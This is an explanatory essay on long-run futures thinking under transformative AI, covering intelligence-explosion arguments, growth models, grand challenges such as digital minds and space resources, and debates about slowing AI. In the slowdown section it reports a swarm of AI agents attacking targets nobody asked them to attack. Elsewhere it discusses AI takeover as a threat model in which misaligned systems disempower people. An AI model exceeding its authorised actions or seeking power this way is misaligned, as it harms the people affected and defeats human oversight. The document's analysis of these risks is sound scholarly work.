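# Thinking about civilisation's long-run future when transformative AI may be near

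## What long-run futures thinking is and how AI changed it

Long-run futures thinking is the attempt to work out how civilisation may turn out over centuries or more, and what people can do about it now. It concerns the lasting, large-scale features of civilisation, such as whether it survives, who holds power and what its members value. Until the twentieth century, the people who wrote about this subject were mostly theologians, philosophers and novelists. Economists and computer scientists now work on it too, many of them because of artificial intelligence. If AI soon does much of the world's scientific research, people alive today may settle questions that earlier generations could leave to remote descendants.

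### How the future becomes a subject

Taken literally, the future of humanity includes everything that will ever happen to anyone, which is too much for any essay to cover. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009, circulated in draft in 2007), the philosopher Nick Bostrom narrows the subject by setting aside details, short-term fluctuations and anything that affects only a limited part of life. He asks how the fundamental features of the human condition will change or stay the same. He grants that people can reasonably disagree about which features are fundamental, but offers some that he thinks almost anyone would accept: whether life from Earth dies out or spreads through the galaxy, whether machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence, whether human biology changes radically, and what happens to population and quality of life. The list reflects a technologist's interests, and a political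 theorist would want to add forms of government, as later writers on AI have in effect done.

Most pictures of the future are not attempts to describe it accurately. Bostrom observes that people have used the future to project their hopes and fears, to entertain and satirise, and to rally ideological movements. He doesn't object to these uses, but he argues that such pictures need different treatment from claims put forward as literally plausible. One can refute a forecast, but not a satire, by showing that the events it describes are unlikely. The distinction is harder to draw in practice because one picture can serve both purposes. Marx's classless society, for example, was both a prediction and a way to rally a movement.

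Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology in 2001, thought that preparing for the future did not require accurate prediction. They wanted knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present and resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these depends on prediction, since experience, for example, is useless unless its lessons will still apply. That seems right, but one can trust that some lessons will carry over and still doubt that anyone can say what technology will look like in 2100. His more useful claim is that predictability comes in degrees, so that ruling out even one outcome counts as some prediction, and that it need not fall the further ahead one looks. An observer may have no idea where a traveller will be one hour into her journey and yet know where she will be after five, because by then she will have arrived.

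### Four families of outcome

Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four families, according to the level of technological capability that civilisation reaches and whether it stays there.

In the extinction family, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. An estimated 99.9% of all species that ever lived have done so. But humans have survived tens of thousands of years of eruptions and meteor impacts, so Bostrom expects the serious danger to come from new hazards, chiefly technologies not yet developed. He cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction within five centuries, but warns that scholars who think the risk is high are also more likely to write books about it. Bostrom's wider term, existential risk, covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

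Recurrent collapse means that civilisation falls, recovers and falls again, indefinitely. Past collapses have all been local, with other societies carrying on. An endless global cycle would need a peculiar cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced society but never strong enough to cause human extinction. Even a small chance of the pattern ending in each cycle would also add up over time. If each cycle had a 5% chance of ending it, through either extinction or lasting recovery, the chance of the pattern lasting fifty cycles would be about 8%.

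In a plateau scenario, development levels off not far above where it is now. Bostrom sees no physical law that would stop it there, and a long series of difficult but feasible steps would only delay it. People might decide to stop, but every country and underground movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce the decision might itself transform the human condition.

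Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a condition that differs radically from ours in at least one respect, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. The main reason to expect it is his technological completion conjecture, which says that a civilisation that continues its research will eventually gain every important capability that is possible. The change could come gradually or very fast.

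Recurrent collapse and the plateau become less likely the further ahead we look, since both require civilisation to stay within a narrow band. Looking further ahead helps much less in judging whether extinction or posthumanity is more likely, because the cumulative probability of each rises with time. The scheme is also limited because, as Bostrom points out, its vertical axis measures capability, not value. A trillion people living freely and a trillion living under a permanent tyranny therefore belong to the same family of scenarios. That is a large omission for anyone who wants to know what to aim for. Much of the recent work on AI concerns this gap, especially lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its rulers or values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

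### What earlier people expected

The major religions all teach something about the end of the world or the final destiny of humanity. Philosophers later described that destiny as the result of historical change. Hegel saw history as the growth of freedom, and Marx saw it as a series of class struggles that would end in a classless society.

Expectations about ordinary material life have a different history. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1996), in *Visions of the Future*, divides it into three phases. From prehistory to about 1700, people did not expect life to improve for most of humanity. Between roughly 1700 and 1950, science, capitalism and a growing sense of democracy led people to expect a better future. Since then, events such as Hiroshima and Chernobyl have added anxiety to that hope. A medieval Christian who awaited the Last Judgement still belongs to the first phase, because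 Heilbroner considers only worldly expectations.

Bostrom attributes the long first phase to technology changing so slowly that only a comparison across many centuries would have revealed it. Nobody had the archaeology to make that comparison, so a cyclical view of history, in which every rise ends in a decline, seemed natural. The second boundary is less certain than the first. If it marks when educated people stopped assuming that things would get better, the First World War or the Depression fits at least as well as 1950.

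After 1945 the study of the future became a small profession. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the air force. Environmental writers reached far more people. Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* followed within a decade. *The Limits to Growth* sold 30 million copies. Bostrom describes the two later books as predicting economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. That fits Ehrlich's book better than the Club of Rome's, whose standard model run put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

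### Good's argument and the basic terms

A separate line of thought about machines began in the same years, though few people noticed it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more, a baby Newton, which they would educate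 and ask to design its own successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The classic statement came three years later in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so by the end of the twentieth century.

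The dates were wrong, but the argument does not depend on them. A more serious gap is that Good's premises lead to only one machine that is better at designing machines, while an explosion needs a long series of them, each arriving quickly. As Bostrom puts the sceptic's case, researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further step takes more intelligence than the last, and progress takes off only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including processes that only speed up progress by some multiple and ones that fizzle out.

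Current usage of "intelligence explosion" is less strict than Good's about where the process starts and more specific about its pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. This loop can start before any machine surpasses everyone at everything, because the systems need only be good at AI research. Better software can also be put to use almost immediately, whereas new chips take time to manufacture. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think the loop could overcome diminishing returns and other frictions, but they call the evidence preliminary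 and sometimes mixed.

"Transformative AI" is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by this effect, whereas "intelligence explosion" refers to speed. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to guide a foundation's grant-making. Because it leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could be able to do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that causes a change on that scale. It could be able to perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Or the technology that drives the change could itself be AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

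The two remaining terms describe levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Karnofsky found a stricter definition in use in 2016, which required success at any intellectual task a human can perform. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. The terms are not interchangeable. For example, a government could transform society with automated surveillance that fell well short of AGI, and engineers could reach superintelligence over many decades without an intelligence explosion.

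### What the prospect changes

When Bostrom considered extinction, he used a horizon of a hundred thousand years. He thought superintelligence might arrive within a few centuries, which was one reason to consider those centuries critical. Chan and colleagues now hold that companies may fully automate AI research within a few years, and they want governments to take that possibility seriously. Some in the industry go further. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading developers were saying the "singularity" had arrived, by which they meant that machines had begun to speed up their own evolution. Company leaders stand to benefit from such claims, which are weak evidence of anything except what they believe or want others to believe.

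In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. If this faster view is right, many of the people who will make decisions about new weapons, the legal standing of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space already work in politics, business or the civil service. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, which would put about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

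The consequences themselves need not arrive so quickly. The foundation Open Philanthropy has compared AI with the industrial revolution, whose eventual effect on the world may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead. On that comparison, what happens in the next few decades could more or less settle an outcome that takes much longer to unfold. (This is a weaker idea than lock-in. An outcome can be nearly inevitable without being permanent once it comes.)

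Nuclear weapons had already given a few officials the power to end a civilisation. AI adds the possibility that people now living will also settle who rules after them and by what values. This changes the kind of reasoning required. Bostrom's completion conjecture suits the question of where technology ends up more or less regardless of the path. But he also noted that the effects of a capability may depend on the order in which technologies appear and on the laws and institutions around them. If the transition is close, those are the things people can still influence, so the path matters more than the endpoint. If AI progress stalls, much of the urgency disappears, though the older dangers remain.

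### Kinds of evidence

People who argue about the long run draw on different kinds of evidence, and much depends on matching the evidence to the question. Economists use growth models and measurements of AI progress to estimate how fast change could come under certain assumptions. Physics helps establish what is possible and where development might reach a limit, but not when this would happen. The historical record shows how long the effects of a conquest, a constitution or a religion have lasted, though it is hard to know whether those cases carry over to a world with advanced AI.

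People use forecasts for probabilities and dates, but forecasts are only as good as the thought behind them. Karnofsky gave the expert surveys of his day little weight because he believed that most respondents had answered quickly, without breaking the question into parts. A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could unfold. Readers can use it to check whether a chain of events is coherent and to notice decisions they had overlooked, but it is poor evidence of likelihood, since every added detail makes the whole account less probable. Visions of a good outcome help clarify what is worth wanting, and planners can work backward from them to ask what would have to happen first. Surveys of public opinion are evidence of what people hope for, fear and would tolerate. They are evidence about the future mainly to the extent that the public can influence it.

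## The argument that long-run questions must be faced now

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes the fullest case for facing long-run questions now. The research organisation Forethought published it in March 2025. The argument rests on four premises.

1. AI will greatly speed up technological change.
2. Faster change will force decisions that are consequential and hard to reverse.
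3. Society cannot leave all of those decisions to superintelligent advisers who arrive later.
4. People who think about the decisions now will make them better.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Growth models are evidence for the speed of change, and the historical record is the main evidence for how hard a decision will be to reverse. Whether advisers will arrive in time depends on the order of events, which people can only estimate from forecasts, scenarios and their knowledge of how slowly institutions move. The natural evidence for the value of thinking ahead would be a record of past attempts to prepare for new technology, but MacAskill and Moorhouse offer little such evidence.

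The argument does not require certainty about all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but they defend their advice on the grounds that little would be lost if much of the preparation proved unnecessary, as with home insurance. That defence works for research and training, but less well for a treaty or a ban, which has drawbacks whether or not the explosion comes.

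### A century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In their version, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in October 1962, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

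In the actual Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy took almost a week to settle on a naval blockade, and many of his advisers at first wanted an air strike. At ten times the speed, he would have had about fifteen hours. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

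Acceleration causes difficulty because it is uneven. Technology speeds up, while people need as long as ever to read a report, change their minds or learn to trust one another. If everything had run ten times faster, including Kennedy's thoughts and the Soviet ships, the Cuban missile crisis would have gone exactly as it did. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also lag. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American drug regulator, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it had to give fifteen days' public notice.

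The figure of 31 hours is misleading in one respect. AI will not make presidents think ten times faster, so a future crisis that consists of human moves may last about as long as the Cuban missile crisis did. The time between crises shrinks instead. After the 1962 crisis, the superpowers took until the following summer to agree on a hotline and a partial test ban. If technology had been moving ten times faster, they would have had about eight years' worth of new weapons to deal with by then.

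Research fields will also speed up unequally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, than in drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. This could change the order in which technologies arrive. If designing a pathogen comes to depend mostly on computation, while testing a vaccine still takes months of human trials, dangerous new pathogens will arrive before the vaccines against them.

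### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenge" to mean a development that forces a consequential and hard-to-reverse decision. They start with AI takeover, in which systems whose goals conflict with human interests disempower people. They then list highly destructive weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones; new ways for a small group to seize power; and technologies that could lock in a regime's values. Other challenges are the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of space, competition that rewards recklessness, and AI's effects on how people form their beliefs. They also list abundance, which society could fail to share, and "unknown unknowns", which may include most of the technologies to come.

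Some of these outcomes are harder to undo than others. A legislature can amend a bad law on who pays for the damage an AI agent causes, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. The treatment of digital minds and the ownership of space are useful test cases because they sound remote but could come up for decision soon.

Companies may soon run vast numbers of AI systems without anyone knowing whether those systems have experiences, since scientists have no agreed criterion for consciousness even in animals. The systems' behaviour will be a poor guide, because companies have a reason to make them seem to have feelings, which customers want in companions and assistants. Companies also have a reason to train systems to deny that they are sentient, or to say that they like to serve, because a product with recognised interests is inconvenient. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the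 possible result with factory-farmed chickens, which breeders have selected for fast growth and which have no say in it.

Even if scientists fully understood consciousness, hard legal questions would remain. An operator could make many copies of a digital mind, or delete it and later restore it with its memories intact, so it is unclear what would count as killing it. Voting rules made for humans could also fit digital minds badly. If a country with 50 million human voters gave every running copy a vote, anyone with the money to run 51 million copies of one system could control its elections.

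MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about rights to own property, make contracts and sue. They also suggest minimum design standards, which would require that a sentient system can refuse a task for good reason and say it wants to leave its circumstances. They don't recommend granting as many rights as possible. An AI that can pursue its goals legally has less reason to deceive people, but one with property and legal standing also starts any bid for power from a stronger position. Granting too few rights or too many could be a lasting mistake. Owners of billions of profitable systems would resist emancipation, and a parliament that had given digital citizens the vote could hardly take it back, especially if those citizens were a majority.

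Timing matters more for claims on space resources. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the solar system could eventually be far larger than everything on Earth. A country or company that got there first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. The first claims on other star systems could be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack, and if so, whoever settles one first will keep it. Nobody has experience of such a war, so this view deserves less confidence than the figure for sunlight.

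The last major agreement on space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has barely changed in nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected diplomats to reach important new agreements by about 2027. They suggest rules that would take effect only later, for instance once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Another option is to require broad international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. This may be easy to pass now because few governments care about such missions yet. Such a moratorium would leave the decision to better-informed people. Questions about digital minds are harder to postpone, because companies will keep building systems that may deserve moral concern while philosophers argue about them.

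### When better advisers come too late

A sceptic could accept all of this and still hold that the only urgent job is alignment, making AI systems' goals match what people intend, since an aligned superintelligence could then work out digital rights and space law far better than anyone can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that deferral (leaving a question to later people or superintelligent advisers) is often right. For example, chemists gain little by searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for techniques that reshape human preferences, because both will probably arrive late.

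Deferral fails most clearly when a problem arrives before the AI that could help solve it. Propagandists may have AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before regulators have AI that can advise them on how to respond. A politician or company head might use AI of only middling ability to seize a government, and a wiser superintelligence built afterwards would not fix this, because the usurper would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since it is easier for AI systems to help people who already hold some power than to seize power themselves.

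Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes long before the problem does. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, for example, and these may affect how large drone armies become. Treaties can also take years to negotiate, and the parties will still need to trust one another, however well the treaties are drafted. A minister who first hears about digital minds during an intelligence explosion will have to rely on whatever she already knows. She may also have been elected years earlier, by voters who did not know what she would have to decide.

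Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. John Rawls imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the race for superintelligence. They suppose that the United States or China would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The expected amount is the same, so the preference depends on diminishing returns.

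Suppose the value of resources rises with their square root. Two rival countries with equal chances of winning would each accept any guaranteed share above 25%, because a quarter of the resources is worth half as much as all of them. That leaves plenty of room for a deal. If one country pulls ahead and has a 90% chance, it will demand at least 81%, and once it has won it gains nothing by sharing. The opportunity shrinks gradually, and the country that expects to fall behind should be keener to sign. The main weakness of such a deal is enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make these promises credible, and hope that AI can help.

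Deferral also works only if decision-makers can get good advice and are willing to take it. Researchers can make that advice available sooner by collecting data and framing precise questions, and even a few months' gain might let it arrive before the problem does. Officials may have to change procurement and privacy rules. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best models available to the public. Trust will also take time to build. Politicians could already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

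People can also influence what kind of advice AI gives. An AI adviser might flatter a president or make him question his assumptions, and it might help him against his rivals or refuse to. Developers try to decide such things in a model specification, a document describing how an AI system should behave. It should cover, for example, what the system does when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution.

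Access to superintelligent advice is harder to get right. If only a few company heads have it, nobody else will be well placed to hold them to account, but unrestricted access could help someone build a biological weapon. Anyone who plans to leave the hard questions to superintelligence should want people to work on all of this now.

### Does thinking ahead help?

The premise that early thought is valuable has the least support of the four. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. A committee on the future in that year might have said sensible things about aerial bombing, but it would have had nothing to say about computer security.

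They therefore favour preparation that does not depend on getting the details right. Governments could recruit experts in each area and adopt AI tools that check arguments or make forecasts. They could also agree on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, at which everyone would recognise that an intelligence explosion had begun. This advice is sensible, but it supports building general competence much more than making detailed plans for the distant future.

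The case for making rules early is that precedents can last, in some cases for sixty years, but mistaken rules can last just as long. A treaty on asteroid mining written in 2027 by diplomats who doubt that AI matters could constrain successors who know better. Temporary rules reduce this danger, though a country that benefits from one will want to keep it.

### If only alignment matters

Many people who expect superintelligence think that if alignment fails, humanity loses control and no other preparation matters, and that if it succeeds, AI will solve the remaining problems. Problems that arise early and opportunities that may be lost early count against the second claim. The remaining disagreement is largely about how likely takeover is. Someone who thinks it is 90% likely will expect other preparations to matter in one future out of ten, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely will expect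 them to matter in nine out of ten. The more pessimistic person can reasonably spend most of their effort on preventing takeover.

Even so, a person who focuses only on alignment can make things worse. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, merging all advanced AI work into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give extraordinary power to whoever ran the project. "Aligned" also leaves open whose intentions count, so a dictator could consider an AI aligned because it obeys him.

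### Deferral as the wiser course

A better argument for waiting is that later people will know more. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives the example of a philanthropist who has a 60% chance of using a resource correctly, for a gain of 1 unit, when a person in the future would have an 80% chance. The philanthropist should pass the resource on, and should be willing to give up to 0.2 units to do so. Money also grows in the meantime. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years.

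The calculation assumes that the later person will still have the choice. Otherwise, the value of waiting is 0.8 multiplied by the probability that the choice remains open, and waiting is better only if this probability is above 75%. The calculation also assumes that the later person shares the philanthropist's aims. An intelligence explosion puts both assumptions in doubt, because one group could take control of the decision and exclude everyone else. Waiting still makes sense where people can easily keep a question open, as they perhaps can with interstellar settlement, but somebody has to act early to keep it open.

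### Slowing AI to gain time

If people have too little time to think, they could try to slow AI down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a long lead could proceed carefully, and that mandatory safety tests would slow the fastest phase. They also raise the stranger idea of starting the intelligence explosion earlier so that it is less steep. Developers who had already found the easy software improvements would have fewer left to make all at once. This would be risky because nobody knows how much AI progress is enough to set off the explosion.

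The most prominent call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek global coordination. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if spent on alignment, and would also give the public more time to deliberate.

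In 2023, an open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. Amodei did not sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He now explains that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The same question applies to society's long-run choices. A slowdown gives people time to think about digital minds or the sharing of power, but it does little to help with those issues if nobody uses the time to think about them.

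How much time a slowdown would gain also matters. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

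The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by roughly two and four weeks respectively, and the six-week training delay by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a far longer slowdown. But even if the true delays were several times longer, they would still be far shorter than the time most treaties take to negotiate.

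Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. The mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's approach to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic had listed its shares that November and would lose heavily from a halt. That is a reason to look closely at Amodei's case against pausing, but it does not refute his point about rival states.

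Political support for any slowdown was thin when he first called for one. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold China back. Many long-run questions could wait if governments agreed to a pause of several years, but a delay of a few months would barely weaken the case for starting now.

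### Cluelessness

The argument assumes that people can tell which choices will make the long run better. The philosopher James Lenman famously questioned this in 2000. An act's effects spread for centuries, largely because small events change who is born. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and thereby saves a distant ancestor of Hitler. If most consequences are like this, people are clueless, meaning they have no reasonable basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

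Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that some cluelessness is harmless. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a benefactor, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves was more troubled by cases where there are definite reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no principled way to weigh those reasons against each other.

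In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) respond to the broader doubt that any act has predictable long-run effects. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green. Its path is unpredictable, but if it falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is persistent in the same way, so making it less likely has a lasting effect. Their example is an asteroid defence system that would cost $20 billion and halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

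The golf ball example shows how an effect can last, but not whether it will be good. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that the technology for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Greaves and colleagues concede that preventing extinction looks less valuable on some moral views, such as the view that future lives will be bad overall. They answer that people with such views should still try to influence what AI systems value, because those systems may also persist.

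Greaves worried in 2016 about decisions whose long-run effects could plausibly be good or bad, and AI forces many such decisions. Legal rights for digital minds might prevent a conflict or help one side win it. Even telling governments about the intelligence explosion could make them more careful or persuade them to race. Cluelessness therefore weakens the case for specific long-run policies much more than the case for keeping options open. It is not a reason to ignore the long run, because a government that does so still affects the long-run future, without trying to choose how.

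### The hinge of history

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill had the impression that many people who care about the long run thought there was more than a 30% chance that this was true of the present century. In a later paper, he measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He finds two main reasons to think the present is unusually influential: technology may have made extinction unusually likely, and AI may soon let someone lock in civilisation's values indefinitely. He still concludes that the claim is quite unlikely to be true.

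His first argument concerns the prior probability, which is assigned before looking at the particular evidence. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, traces it to the principle that people should reason as if they were a random sample of everyone in their reference class. If the host of a party secretly admires one of the twenty guests most, each guest should start with a 5% credence that they are that guest. By the same reasoning, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

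Mogensen replies that the calculation must allow for uncertainty about how many people are to come. To illustrate this with centuries instead of people, let *N* be the number of centuries left, counting this one. If *N* were known, the prior probability that this century is the most influential of them would be 1/*N*. Since *N* is unknown, the prior should be the average of 1/*N* over its possible values, written E(1/*N*), which can be very different from 1/E(*N*). Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that *N* is ten million. The expected number of centuries is about nine million, so 1/E(*N*) is about one in nine million. But the correct prior, E(1/*N*), is just over 10%, because if this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one left.

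That can look like a trick, since the prior is as low as MacAskill says if humanity does last for ten million centuries. But people who worry about extinction want to know whether it will last that long. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim includes a vast future population, so it assumes that humanity survives the danger Parfit had in mind.

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has risen with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of how long the future might be and held many moral beliefs that now seem badly wrong. If the trend continues, later people will be better placed than we are, and altruists should save resources for them. Mogensen answers that the comparison mainly shows that our own time is unusual, which MacAskill's first argument implies is improbable. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. If investing means using resources for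 the sake of the distant future, everything a person does for the long run counts as investing, and no long-run spending is left to compare it with.

*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* makes a different complaint about the prior, which is that MacAskill's paper has no detailed discussion of how to choose one. This seems fair because so much depends on the prior.

The dispute matters most to a donor who has to choose between spending now and investing for later centuries. The case for preparing does not depend on this century being the most influential. For example, a decision about the legal status of digital minds could deserve years of thought even if a hundred other centuries are more influential. The low prior does count against the claim that AI will soon cause an upheaval with few parallels in history, so people who make that claim need strong evidence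 about the speed of change.

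## Models and measurements of how fast change could come

Most estimates of how far AI could speed up technology start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, the pace of progress depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is research effort, the growth rate of technology is

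*g* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

where δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is normally at most 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is above 0, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. History fits this pattern. According to an estimate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, the world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

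AI could change this by making research effort grow with technology. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and let *A* be the efficiency of their software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. As Ord explains, *L* is then computing power multiplied by *A*. With computing power held fixed, the formula gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

Progress therefore speeds up when λ exceeds β and fades when λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues express the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

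The table below gives an example of each case. In each, software efficiency initially doubles in 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. The top row uses the exponents that Chan and colleagues derive from past AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The bottom row uses λ = 0.7 and β = 1, chosen for illustration.

| Returns to research (*r*) | First doubling | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine | Final pace (start = 1) |
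|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 24 months | 107 months | 0.15 |

The evidence on which row is right is weak. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. For two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Keeping the same *r* but setting λ to 1 would lengthen the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

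Estimates of *r* may also be biased in both directions. The historical data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, not on growth like that in the top row.

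### How far the loop could go

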